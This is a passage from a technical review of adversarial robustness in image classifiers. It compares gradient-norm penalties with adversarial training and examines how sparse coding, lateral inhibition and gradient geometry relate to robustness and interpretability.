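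Several defences built on small gradients had turned out to rely on gradient masking, and Finlay and Oberman wrote that researchers now viewed such methods with "a healthy dose of skepticism". According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, no earlier work had shown competitive robustness on ImageNet with a gradient penalty.

### A penalty on natural images alone

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to a simple version of the objective:

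0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇L(x)‖₁

The budget ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 is the factor by which the network's preprocessing rescales pixel values. Apart from its two weights, the training objective is the linear estimate of the loss under an L-infinity attack. The network was trained only on natural, unperturbed images. It is a base-size Swin transformer, which divides the picture into patches and combines information from patches within the same window. Training started from an ordinarily trained ImageNet network and lasted 100 epochs, or passes through the dataset. The comparison network had the same starting point but was adversarially trained.

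| Training | Unperturbed | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty achieved 92 per cent of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in about 63 per cent of the computing time. A slightly stronger penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5 per cent and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by about 1.5 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods may have nearly tied at 1/255 partly because the adversarial training was designed for 4/255. On CIFAR-10, with a small ResNet and a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 39.6 per cent with the penalty and 42.1 per cent with adversarial training, but the network trained with the penalty was eight points more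 accurate on unperturbed images.

Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for these results. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's other attacks caused errors on only another 0.02 per cent of the images, and adding two more attacks caused errors on another 0.08 per cent. The regularised network was 64 per cent accurate on images with perturbations designed for the adversarially trained network, and 54 per cent accurate when the perturbations were designed for the regularised network itself. If its gradients had been misleading, the perturbations designed for the other network might well have been more effective.

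Training on one-step FGSM examples also relies on a linear approximation but, unlike the gradient penalty, it collapsed in the same setting. After 57 epochs, the FGSM-trained network classified 52 per cent of images correctly against FGSM but less than 10 per cent against a 100-step PGD attack.

### ReLU and smooth activations

To find out why earlier attempts had failed, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but no kink at zero. This reduced accuracy to zero, so they first retrained all versions briefly, including the one with ReLUs. They then trained one copy of each for 50 epochs with the gradient penalty and another with adversarial training.

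| Activation | Gradient penalty: unperturbed | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: unperturbed | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth activations added one or two points to adversarial training but more than 23 points to the gradient penalty, probably because training with the penalty requires differentiating the network twice. In a ReLU network, the penalty depends on the slope of the linear piece that contains the image. Its derivative captures how a change in the weights alters that slope, but not how it moves the borders between pieces, so an update may leave the image on a steeper piece. With a smooth activation, the slope changes gradually, and the derivative includes this effect.

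Gradient regularisation can still work with ReLUs. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used standard ReLUs and became considerably more robust. Their finite differences compare the loss at two points, which may lie on either side of a kink, so their penalty can capture some of the kinks that an exact derivative misses. The ResNet-50 experiment also used only one recipe, with a strong penalty, and a weaker penalty might have preserved more of the ReLU network's accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues mention another possible reason for the earlier failures: even smooth networks collapsed without an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and a very low initial learning rate.

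### What the gradient norms show

Before training anything, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss gradient of publicly available networks on 10,000 ImageNet images. They also computed separate averages for the images that a network still classified correctly after a ten-step PGD attack and for the rest. All norms in the table are L1 norms.

| Network | Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean norm, all images | Mean norm, correct after PGD | Mean norm, wrong after PGD |
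|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 35.0% | 57 | 12 | 87 |
| Swin, base | Ordinary | 0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin, base | Adversarial | 56.2% | 37 | 11 | 76 |
| Swin, large | Ordinary | 0% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin, large | Adversarial | 59.6% | 34 | 7 | 76 |

Adversarially trained classifiers have a mean input gradient norm 50 to 100 times smaller than classifiers trained normally. This correlation alone doesn't show that a small gradient makes a classifier robust. Adversarial training flattens the loss around the training images, so the small gradient could be a by-product while something else makes the classifier robust.

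The comparison within a network is weaker evidence than it appears. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the figure of 0.03 comes from only about 25 images, on which gradient masking had stopped PGD but not AutoAttack. For the ordinary Swin networks, the images that survived PGD had average gradient norms of 546 and 286, far larger than the average for any robust network. AutoAttack broke these images too. Ten steps of PGD may have been too few for them.

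In the robust networks, the "wrong after PGD" column includes images that the network had already misclassified before the attack as well as those it misclassified only after it. The overall means equal the weighted averages of the last two columns only if both groups are counted. In the robust ResNet-50, the already misclassified images make up 60 per cent of the column. The loss gradient tends to be large on these images because the network gives the correct class a low probability. The difference between 12 and 87 therefore partly reflects whether the network classified an image correctly before the attack, rather than how robust the image was.

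The training experiment is better evidence of a causal effect. Adding the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0 to 51.6 per cent, although training included no attacks. But the curvature of the loss along its most curved direction also fell, from about a million on average to 0.79, even though the objective has no curvature term. Since the bound derived above fails at high curvature, this drop may matter as much as the smaller gradient. The experiment shows that training with the penalty makes a smooth network more robust, but not how much robustness a smaller gradient would bring if the curvature stayed the same.

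The gradient at the natural image also doesn't explain the advantage of adversarial training. The two robust Swin networks had the same average L2 gradient norm, 0.31, and nearly the same curvature, but differed by 4.5 points under AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that both the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the regularised network along the path of a five-step attack. Its loss also departed from a straight line about twice as much, on average, for random perturbations within the budget. This is likely because the penalty acts only at natural images, while adversarial training also shapes the loss at the perturbed images that attacks reach.

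Another experiment fits this explanation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took the adversarially trained network and applied the gradient penalty to attacked images for one epoch. It reached 56.5 per cent, slightly above the 56.1 per cent of adversarial training alone, so most of its robustness came from the adversarial training.

### Pushing gradients onto edges

The gradients of robust networks also look like the input image, whereas those of ordinary networks look like noise. To measure this, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed an edge map by squaring the horizontal and vertical rates of change in brightness at each pixel and adding the squares. They then correlated the logarithm of the edge map with the logarithm of the class-score gradient's size at each pixel. The correlation was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin network and +0.56 for both robust ones. The negative correlation means that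 the ordinary network's gradients tended to be larger in flat regions of the image.

To test whether this pattern contributes to robustness, they trained a network to produce it. For each image, they picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigned higher probability, and computed the gradient of that class's score. The training loss rewarded high cosine similarity between this gradient and the edge map. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the objective did not directly penalise the size of the gradient. The network classified 76.8 per cent of unperturbed images correctly and 35.0 per cent under AutoAttack. The latter figure is about 62 per cent of what adversarial training achieved.

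Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues see this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but the gradient norm may still have played a part. To first order, a label survives an L-infinity attack of size ε only if the margin exceeds ε times the L1 norm of the margin's gradient. For the images whose labels survived, training must therefore have lowered that norm relative to the margin, whether or not the objective includes it.

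A plausible explanation is that the procedure pushes the score gradients of all likely classes towards the same edge map. The margin gradient is the difference between two of these gradients, which largely cancel if they point in nearly the same direction and have similar lengths. Measuring the margin gradient of the edge-trained network would test this explanation.

Two variants of the objective failed, which also suggests that gradients resembling the image are not enough for robustness. The first compared the edge map with the absolute value of the gradient. The network learned gradients that lay on the edges but flipped sign from pixel to pixel, and it did not become robust. The second used the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of a class score, and the similarity was still zero after 27 epochs.

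### Noise and common corruptions

Gradient regularisation has a close theoretical link with random noise. Finlay and Oberman cite a 1995 result by Christopher Bishop that training on images with added Gaussian noise is equivalent to penalising the squared L2 norm of the gradient. For an output f with target y and squared error, small noise of standard deviation s raises the average loss by about

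s²‖∇f‖² + s²(f − y) · (sum of the curvatures of f)

When the predictions are close to their targets, the second term is small and a gradient penalty remains. By this argument, a network trained with the penalty should tolerate noise it was not trained on.

Finlay and Oberman provide indirect support from randomised smoothing, a procedure that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The more consistently the network answers, the larger the L2 distance within which the procedure can certify that the answer won't change. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 0.25, it certified a correct answer for 53 per cent of images with the regularised network and 10 per cent with an undefended one. Two networks trained specifically for the procedure reached 60 and 74 per cent. At a distance of 1, the regularised network fell to 10 per cent, which is no better than giving every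 image the same answer, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size.

When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned with the penalty on noisy images instead of clean ones, accuracy under AutoAttack barely rose, from 51.7 to 52.0 per cent.

There is much less evidence on robustness to common corruptions. Neither Finlay and Oberman nor Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report results on them. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) describes an experiment with corrupted CIFAR-10 images, based on the hypothesis that smoother gradients make a network more robust to corruption. Its derivative penalty improved accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 by only 1.04 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.6.

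Penalizing the slope at the original image may have little influence on how the classifier responds to changes as large as those caused by fog. A light fog might change every pixel value of a 224 by 224 image by 0.1, a change with an L2 length of 39. The largest perturbation within a budget of 4/255 has a length of only 6.1.

### Current robustness figures

Adversarial training still produces the most robust ImageNet classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests with AutoAttack. The best ImageNet entry had an accuracy of 78.8 per cent on unperturbed images and 62.1 per cent under perturbations of size 4/255. It is a large, adversarially trained Swin network whose features were then modified with a method called MeanSparse. AutoAttack results may slightly overestimate the robustness this method provides, since RobustBench lists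 a CIFAR-10 model of the same kind whose accuracy fell from 75.3 to 73.1 per cent under an adapted attack.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) selected four adversarially trained classifiers for their high robustness. They confirmed an accuracy of 62.3 per cent on 1,000 images for the best one, also a large Swin network. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the two figures are indistinguishable.

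Much larger models do better. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reached 71.0 per cent accuracy at 4/255. Their code page (UCSC-VLAA, 2024) lists the model's accuracy on unperturbed images as 83.9 per cent. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests these models as image encoders in systems that combine pictures with text.

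The 51.6 to 52.5 per cent from gradient regularisation is almost 20 points below the best of these results, but most of that gap comes from differences in the size of the model and its training set. With the same Swin architecture and starting point, the gap is about four points. The penalty also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, by 6.4 points in the Swin experiment, compared with 7.0 for adversarial training. Bunzel found an average loss of 8.5 points across 30 robust ImageNet models, relative to ordinary networks of the same architecture.

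Penalising the gradient norm was attractive in practice mainly because it took less computation than adversarial training, but adversarial training now takes less than it did. Wang and colleagues train mostly on shrunken images with a single attack step, then finish with a short phase at full resolution with three steps. In a test with a smaller transformer, using one step instead of three in the long first phase gave the same robust accuracy, 52.5 per cent under PGD, for half the computation. A training step with a one-step attack needs four passes through the network, one fewer than double backpropagation.

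## Must a unit be insensitive at the input it prefers?

A unit's input gradient need not be zero at its preferred input. A smooth function has zero gradient at a maximum, but many units' responses have no maximum, and where one exists, the images that researchers call preferred inputs usually lie some way from it. The size of the gradient at a preferred input depends on the shape of the response.

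### Three response shapes

A linear unit's response is a weighted sum of the pixel values, r(x) = w·x. Its gradient is w at every image, so the unit is exactly as sensitive at its preferred inputs as anywhere else.

A ReLU neuron that takes pixels as input has zero gradient where its weighted sum is negative and a gradient equal to its weight vector w where the sum is positive. Its preferred inputs are all in the positive region, where it is most sensitive. If the neuron is active for one image in a hundred, its gradient norm averages ‖w‖/100 over the dataset but equals ‖w‖ at every preferred input. A selective ReLU neuron can therefore look insensitive when averaged over a dataset and still be easy to disturb at the images it responds to.

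A bell-shaped unit responds most strongly to one image p, and its response falls with the distance t from p:

r(x) = exp(−t²/2s²), where t = ‖x − p‖₂

For tuning of width s, the gradient norm at distance t from the peak is (t/s²) · exp(−t²/2s²), which is zero at the peak and largest at t = s.

| Response, as a share of the peak | Distance from the peak | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
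| 99% | 0.14 s | 0.14/s |
| 90% | 0.46 s | 0.41/s |
| 61% | s | 0.61/s |
| 14% | 2s | 0.27/s |

Halving the tuning width s doubles the steepest slope on the bell's flanks. Narrower tuning also makes the unit easier to disturb at the peak, even though the gradient there is zero for any width. A perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the peak response by 3 per cent if s is 2 and by 39 per cent if s is 0.5. For bells of equal height, greater selectivity therefore means greater sensitivity at the preferred input, whereas Klindt and colleagues expected meaningful directions to be both highly selective and insensitive there.

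At the peak of a symmetrical bell, random noise lowers the response as much as an attack of the same length, because the response depends only on the distance from p. On the flanks, where the gradient is not zero, an attack typically changes the response more than noise of the same length.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it can only approximate a bell-shaped response. The approximation may look more like a pyramid, whose sides are equally steep up to the tip. In that case the gradient is large even at an image very close to the maximum.

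### Preferred photographs and true peaks

The dataset image that excites a unit most is only the best of a finite collection. Unless it sits exactly on a peak of the unit's response, some small change to its pixels will raise the response further, so the gradient there is not zero. A photograph that produces 90 per cent of a bell-shaped unit's peak response already has about two thirds of the steepest possible gradient, as the table shows. The macaque recordings of Guo and colleagues suggest that the best photograph can fall far short of the peak, since perturbed images made the recorded sites fire much faster than photographs from their most preferred categories did.

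Synthetic images come closer to maximizing a unit's activation, but the gradient may not be zero there either. Pixel values have a limited range, and the image that most activates a linear unit has every pixel at its minimum or maximum value. The gradient at that image is as large as anywhere else and points outside the allowed range.

Some units in trained networks have something like a bell-shaped peak. In *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, Wang and Ponce (2022) studied 60 units in each of six layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They used an image generator, a network that turns 4,096 numbers into a picture, to find an image that maximised each unit's response. Starting from this image, they searched for the most similar and most different images that produced a fixed lower response. If the peak were a perfectly symmetrical bell, both images would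 be equally far from it. In the second-to-last layer, the most different image was on average 1.77 times as far from the peak as the most similar one, and in the middle layers the ratio was much larger. Searches from random starting points ended further from the first peak, so the units also had several separate peaks.

These results cover only pictures that the generator can produce, with distance measured by perceptual similarity rather than by the size of the pixel change. A unit could have a smooth peak among these pictures and still respond steeply to a faint pixel pattern that the generator never produces. The network was also trained to resist attacks, and ordinary classifiers may have sharper or less regular peaks.

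### Iso-response surfaces and hyperselectivity

An iso-response surface is the set of all images that produce the same response in a unit. Dylan Paiton's essay *Response geometry explains adversarial robustness* compares these surfaces to the contour lines on a topographic map. Altitude is constant along a contour line, and the steepest way up is at right angles to it. Likewise, a small step along an iso-response surface does not change the response, so the step's dot product with the gradient is zero and the gradient is perpendicular to the surface.

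The gradient is larger where the surfaces are closer together. If the surfaces for responses of 1.0 and 1.1 are 0.05 apart, the gradient norm between them is about 2. The most effective attack moves perpendicular to the surfaces, and the gradient norm is the amount it changes the response per unit of length.

In a single layer of ordinary units, a unit's surfaces of equal response are flat, because an input change at right angles to its weights does not change its weighted sum. This holds for a ReLU, a sigmoid or any other pointwise function, meaning one that depends only on the unit's own weighted sum. If units influence one another, such a change usually alters the sums of neighbouring units, whose activity then affects the unit's response, so the surfaces generally curve.

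*Selectivity, hyperselectivity, and the tuning of V1 neurons* (Vilankar and Field, 2017) uses this geometry to distinguish hyperselectivity from classic selectivity in neurons of the primary visual cortex (V1). Classic selectivity concerns only which stimulus produces the strongest response. A neuron can be hyperselective for any stimulus, simple or complex, and outward curvature of its iso-response surfaces makes the response drop around that stimulus.

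Curvature also makes it harder to find the preferred input. Physiologists often estimate it from a neuron's responses to small spots or gratings, a method that works for linear neurons. In simulated networks with four times as many units as pixels, the estimate typically differed from the true preferred input by an angle of 40 degrees, according to a talk by the same researchers, *Gabor limits and hyper-selectivity in the tuning of V1 neurons*.

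### How competition bends the surfaces

Sparse coding is a model in which units compete to explain an image. Each unit k has a feature w_k, and the network looks for responses a_k that rebuild the image x from as few features as possible. It minimises

½ ‖x − Σ a_k w_k‖² + λ Σ |a_k|

where λ sets the price of activity. Paiton and colleagues use a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which solves this problem with lateral inhibition, meaning inhibition between units of the same layer. Each unit has an internal state u_k that changes over time:

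τ · du_k/dt = w_k·x − Σ (w_k·w_n) a_n − u_k, summed over all other units n

The first term is the match between the feature and the image. The sum is the inhibition between units, which is stronger when their features are more similar. A unit's response is u_k − λ if its state u_k exceeds λ, and zero otherwise. The constant τ sets the speed of the process, which runs until the responses settle.

A network with two units shows the effect. Let both features have length 1, with an overlap w₁·w₂ of 0.6, and let λ be 0.5. An image is then described by p, its extent along w₁, and q, its extent at right angles to w₁ on the side of w₂. Once the network has settled, and as long as unit 1 is active, its response is

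- p − 0.5, if q is at most 0.25 and unit 2 is silent
- p − 0.75q − 0.3125, if q is greater than 0.25 and unit 2 is active

At p = 2 and q = 0, the response is 1.5. Moving the image sideways to q = 1 reduces it to 0.94, because unit 2 now accounts for part of the image. Without inhibition, the response would have stayed at 1.5. To keep it at 1.5 at q = 1, p must rise from 2 to 2.56, so the iso-response surface bends away from the origin. Paiton and colleagues call this exo-origin curvature.

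The curvature depends on λ, the strength of the penalty on activity. In *A geometric approach to sparse coding yields insight into nonlinear responses*, Vilankar, Golden and Field trained a network with three features on two-dimensional data. With λ = 0.001, the contours were nearly straight and all three units were active for almost every input. With λ = 0.25, the contours curved, and no more than two units responded substantially to any input.

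### Measuring curvature and selectivity

Paiton and colleagues trained LCA networks on 16 by 16 pixel patches of natural photographs, with 2, 4 and 10 times as many units as pixels. They examined two-dimensional slices of the image space. One axis of each slice was the target unit's own feature, and the other was a perpendicular direction that either pointed towards another unit's feature or was random. For each network, they took 100 units, with 300 slices of each kind per unit, and recorded the response at 900 points in every slice, for a total of 54 million images.

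In each slice, Paiton and colleagues fitted a parabola to the contour at half the maximum response and used the coefficient of the squared term to measure curvature. They also fitted a parabola to the response itself along a line perpendicular to the feature, to measure directly how fast the response falls. In nearly all slices that pointed towards another unit's feature, the contour curved outward. The curvature was greater in larger networks, though the difference between networks with 2 and 4 times as many units as pixels was small compared with the difference between 4 and 10 times.

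The units were also more selective, responding to a narrower range of grating orientations than the units of a linear network or of one with pointwise sigmoids. In a stricter test, Paiton and colleagues compared the LCA with a linear network that had identical weights, so that only the inhibition differed. For each unit, they counted the natural image patches that produced at least half the maximum response. The LCA units had fewer such patches, and these lay at a smaller angle to the unit's feature.

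### From selectivity to robustness

The argument linking curvature to robustness starts from the direction of the gradient. An attack that tries to raise a pointwise unit's response moves parallel to the unit's weights from wherever it starts, so it adds a faint copy of the feature and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. With outward curvature, the gradient also points inwards, so the attack moves towards the feature and then along it. The attacked image therefore has to become more like something the unit is meant to detect. Paiton and colleagues illustrate this with an attack that made the classifier read a handwritten 1 as a 3, and the attacked image also looked like a 3.

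Paiton and colleagues then tested whole classifiers on handwritten digits and on small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. The first layer was either an LCA trained without labels or an ordinary layer of leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of negative sums instead of zero. One or two further layers did the classification, and the two networks in each comparison had the same number of trainable weights. For each of 10,000 test images, the researchers picked a wrong class at random and changed the image in signed gradient steps of 0.005 until the classifier gave that class a probability of 90 per cent. They had rescaled the class scores beforehand so that a given confidence meant about the same accuracy in both networks.

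In all but one comparison, the networks with an LCA layer needed a larger perturbation, measured by the mean squared change per pixel. The advantage was smaller for photographs than for digits and smaller with a deeper classifier. A second attack, which also penalises the length of the perturbation, gave a similar result for one pair of digit networks. All the digit networks were between 98.0 and 98.8 per cent accurate on unperturbed images. On photographs, the LCA networks were one to five percentage points less accurate than their counterparts, at worst 56 per cent against 61.

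The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lateral inhibition. The LCA layer learned to reconstruct images, while the ordinary layer learned to separate classes, so their features also differed. Attacking a network with the LCA's weights but without its inhibition would have separated the two influences, as the selectivity test did. Adding units increases the curvature, but it didn't improve robustness further. Paiton and colleagues suspect that the classifiers, with at most four times as many first-layer units as pixels, were too small to show such an improvement. Since the attack stopped at 90 per cent confidence, the experiment doesn't establish how far away the decision boundary was.

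### The direction of the gradient and its size

Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric argument does not directly concern the size of the perturbation, but they believe that curved surfaces restrict the attacker enough to require larger changes. The later essay's explanation is that fewer images raise a unit's response if its contours bend outwards. But the nearest of those images may still be very close, because wherever the gradient is not zero, an arbitrarily small step along it raises the response.

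In the two-unit example, inhibition makes the gradient longer. While unit 2 is silent, the gradient of unit 1 is (1, 0) in the coordinates p and q, with a norm of 1. Once unit 2 is active, it becomes (1, −0.75), with a norm of 1.25. For two active units whose features overlap by c, the norm is

1 / √(1 − c²)

which is 2.3 for an overlap of 0.9 and 7.1 for an overlap of 0.99. The network has to tell two similar features apart, and it can do so only by amplifying the small difference between them.

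Whether inhibition makes unit 1 more robust depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose the image is at p = 2 and q = 1, and the attacker wants to raise the response to 2. Without inhibition, the response starts at 1.5 and a perturbation of length 0.5 is enough. With inhibition, it starts at 0.94 and the attacker needs a length of 0.85, even though each step has a larger effect. This fits the finding that attacks on LCA networks need larger perturbations. But adversarial sensitivity measures the largest change in response for a given perturbation length, and by that measure the inhibited unit is 25 per cent more sensitive at this image.

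At the preferred direction, where q is zero, inhibition does not change the gradient. For larger perturbations, however, the curvature allows the response to fall further. From p = 2 and q = 0, a perturbation of length 1 can lower the response from 1.5 to 0.50 without inhibition and to 0.44 with it. Hyperselectivity protects a unit against images that would activate it by accident because the response falls as the image moves away from the preferred one, but this also helps an attacker who wants to silence the unit.

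A mathematical guarantee for sparse coding shows the same dependence on overlap. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, consider a linear classifier that takes the settled responses as its input. They prove that no perturbation can change the label if its L2 length is at most

min( τ/2, ρ√(1 − η) / C )

Here τ is the encoder gap, which measures how far the inactive features are from becoming active, ρ is the classifier's margin, and C is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The overlap among features determines η, which is 0 if they are all perpendicular. With just two features, η equals their overlap, so an overlap of 0.99 reduces the second limit to a tenth of its value for perpendicular features. Sparse coding is provably robust only if active features are distinct enough and inactive ones stay inactive.

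### Lateral inhibition in networks trained by backpropagation

Ordinary deep classifiers have no connections within a layer, but their later units can still have curved iso-response surfaces because each depends on many earlier units. Paiton and colleagues point out that the usual training loss does not ensure this curvature. Several researchers have therefore added forms of lateral inhibition to networks trained by backpropagation.

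Some of these methods have little to do with the geometry of sparse coding. *Gradient Mask* (2022), whose name does not refer to gradient masking, uses a scheme inspired by lateral inhibition to filter noisy gradients during backpropagation. It reports higher accuracy under adversarial attack, but the inhibition acts on the learning signal and does not make units compete when the network classifies an image.

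*Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes a network whose units compete. After a convolution, a softmax-based function strengthens the most active unit at each position and weakens the others. The paper proves that this amplifies the gradients of the most active unit, which makes the updates to its weights larger. By the chain rule, the same factor multiplies the gradient that passes back through that unit to the pixels. Unless the weights shrink to compensate, such competition should make a unit more sensitive at the inputs it prefers.

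In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) tested a rule based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are active. For each unit, their rule averages the eight neighbouring values in the layer's input. A weakly active unit gets a high output if this average is near 5/8, and a strongly active one keeps a high output if it is near 3/8, with smooth transitions between the cases. The rule has no trainable parameters. Its inhibition depends on position in the image, whereas the LCA's depends on the similarity of features.

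On handwritten digits with Gaussian, shot or impulse noise, a small convolutional network was 91.7 per cent accurate with the rule and 76.4 per cent without it. The rule lowered its accuracy on clean digits by about a point. The gain was below ten points in a deeper residual network for CIFAR-10, where the rule acted on learned features instead of the image. With the rule, a network that passes information between neighbouring pixels did better under Gaussian and impulse noise but worse under shot noise.

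The controls suggest that a simpler mechanism produces most of the gain. Cohen and Gilmore replaced the rule with a blur that mixes a local average of the layer's input into its output. Depending on the version, accuracy under noise was between 87.2 and 90.9 per cent, or 71 to 95 per cent of the rule's improvement. An earlier filter modelled on how neurons respond to the surroundings of a stimulus reached 86.7 per cent. Cohen and Gilmore attribute the noise resilience to regulating a layer's output by its input, not to the particular rule.

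Local averaging probably protects less well against an attack than against random noise. If eight pixel values have independent noise of standard deviation s, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.35s, but an attacker who raises all eight by ε also raises the average by ε. The experiments tested random noise and bright squares pasted into the image, so the gain under noise isn't evidence of adversarial robustness.

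Cohen and Gilmore also measured where the gradient of the correct class's score was concentrated. With the rule, it was on average about 13 times as large per pixel on the digit as on the background. Without the rule it was about 3 times as large, and the blurs did not increase this ratio even though they recovered most of the noise gain. Concentrating the gradient on the digit made the network less sensitive to changes in the background but more sensitive to changes on the digit. When they replaced background pixels with random values, the network with the rule was 96.3 per cent accurate and the ordinary one 67.0 per cent. When they replaced the same number of pixels on the digit, the network with the rule was 60.5 per cent accurate and the ordinary one 74.4 per cent.

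## Do interpretable directions have smaller gradients at their preferred inputs?

The most direct evidence comes from an appendix by Klindt and colleagues, who found a weak negative correlation between a direction's interpretability index and the size of its input gradient. The meaning of this result depends on how they found and scored the directions and, above all, on how they defined a direction's response, which determines what the gradient measures.

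### Directions from clusters

Klindt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Its tenth layer has 256 units, each the average of one channel, so each image x corresponds to a point y(x) in a 256-dimensional space.

Klindt and colleagues grouped these points with K-means clustering to find directions. The algorithm starts with K provisional centres, assigns each point to the most similar centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They used cosine similarity, which ignores how strongly an image activates the layer as a whole. Each final centre, or centroid, is a typical pattern of activity across the units, and they treated it as a direction. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made no difference to interpretability, so they chose 256 to match the number of units.

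The centroids scored higher on the interpretability index than single units. They also scored higher than directions from PCA, two related methods and a sparse autoencoder, whose best average was −0.0188, against −0.0159 for K-means (in arbitrary units). In recordings from macaque visual cortex and in human brain scans, clusters of activity were also easier to predict than single recording sites or voxels. The gradient and noise tests covered only the artificial network.

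### The interpretability index and human judgement

For a direction u with M = 5 preferred images, the formula for the index is

II(u) = (1/M) Σ sim(x_j, x_k), summed over all j and k from 1 to M

A true average would divide by the number of pairs instead of by M, but this constant factor doesn't change the ranking of directions. The main measure of similarity is LPIPS, which feeds two images to a pretrained network and compares the resulting feature maps. LPIPS is a distance, which presumably explains why the scores are negative. Klindt and colleagues also tried two simpler measures: whether the images share the same average colour and whether they share a label.

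Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against human judgments using a task from Zimmermann and colleagues, in which crowd workers chose which of two new images would activate a unit more. A program did the same task by picking the image that was most similar, according to LPIPS, to any one of the nine strongly activating examples. In the first two stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its choices matched the human ones with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was worse in later layers, so they limited the rest of their analysis to an early layer.

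This supports the index only indirectly. The human data concern single units that respond to ImageNet photographs, whereas the gradient analysis uses centroids and small CIFAR-10 images. The check also tested the program's choices between images, not the index.

Five images are also a very small sample of a direction's behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues made their task harder by drawing the two new images from less extreme parts of a unit's response range. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and people didn't reliably understand the same units in the harder versions as in the easy one. In an automated version of this test, Klindt and colleagues found that centroids scored higher than single units at every level of difficulty, and by the most when the program judged images by colour.

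The gap between centroids and units already existed in an untrained network. Before training, colour best predicted what activated a unit or centroid, and labels became more useful predictors after training. Clustering groups images that produce similar activity, and even random filters respond similarly to images with similar colours. A centroid can therefore have a high index even if the network has not learned to use it as a feature.

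### Moving between two centroids

For the sensitivity analysis, Klindt and colleagues paired each centroid with a distant one and moved along the line between them:

v(α) = α μ_a + (1 − α) μ_b

Here μ_a and μ_b are the two centroids, and values of α below 0 or above 1 continue the line past its ends. They rescaled each v to length 1 and defined its response to an image as minus the distance between the two points:

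f_v(x) = −‖y(x) − v‖

The preferred images are those whose activity lies closest to v. The index was high at both centroids and dropped steeply along the line between them, so the centroids are more interpretable than arbitrary mixtures of two.

This response differs from the dot product y(x)·v, which keeps growing as an image activates the layer more strongly in the proportions given by v. Scale is also a problem, because v has length 1 and Klindt and colleagues don't mention rescaling y(x). Take a layer with two units and v = (1, 0). An image with activity (5, 0) matches the direction perfectly but is 4 away from v, while an image with activity (0.5, 0.5) is 45 degrees off but only 0.71 away. Without rescaling, the second image would be preferred. Rescaling y(x) to length 1 would fix the ranking but also divide the gradient by the original length of y(x), so images that activate the layer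 strongly would tend to have smaller gradient norms.

### The gradient of a distance

The derivative of a vector's length with respect to the vector is the vector divided by its length. Let e(x) be the vector of length 1 that points from v to the image's activity:

e(x) = (y(x) − v) / ‖y(x) − v‖

By the chain rule, with J(x) the Jacobian of the layer,

∇f_v(x) = −J(x)ᵀ e(x), so ‖∇f_v(x)‖ = ‖J(x)ᵀ e(x)‖

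The gradient of the response is therefore a weighted sum of the units' gradients, with the entries of e(x) as weights. The distance cancels out, so the gradient's norm doesn't shrink merely because the image is close to the centroid. The response is shaped like a cone, which is equally steep all the way to the tip if the Jacobian stays the same. The gradient is undefined only at the tip, where y(x) equals v.

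With the squared distance, the gradient would be

∇(−‖y(x) − v‖²) = −2 ‖y(x) − v‖ J(x)ᵀ e(x)

which does go to zero at the centroid. Suppose a layer has two units whose gradients are perpendicular, with lengths 3 and 1, and an image differs from v only in the first unit. The gradient norm of the distance is 3 whether the image is 2 away or 0.1 away. For the squared distance, the norm is 12 at the first image and 0.6 at the second.

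### Lower norms at a direction's own images

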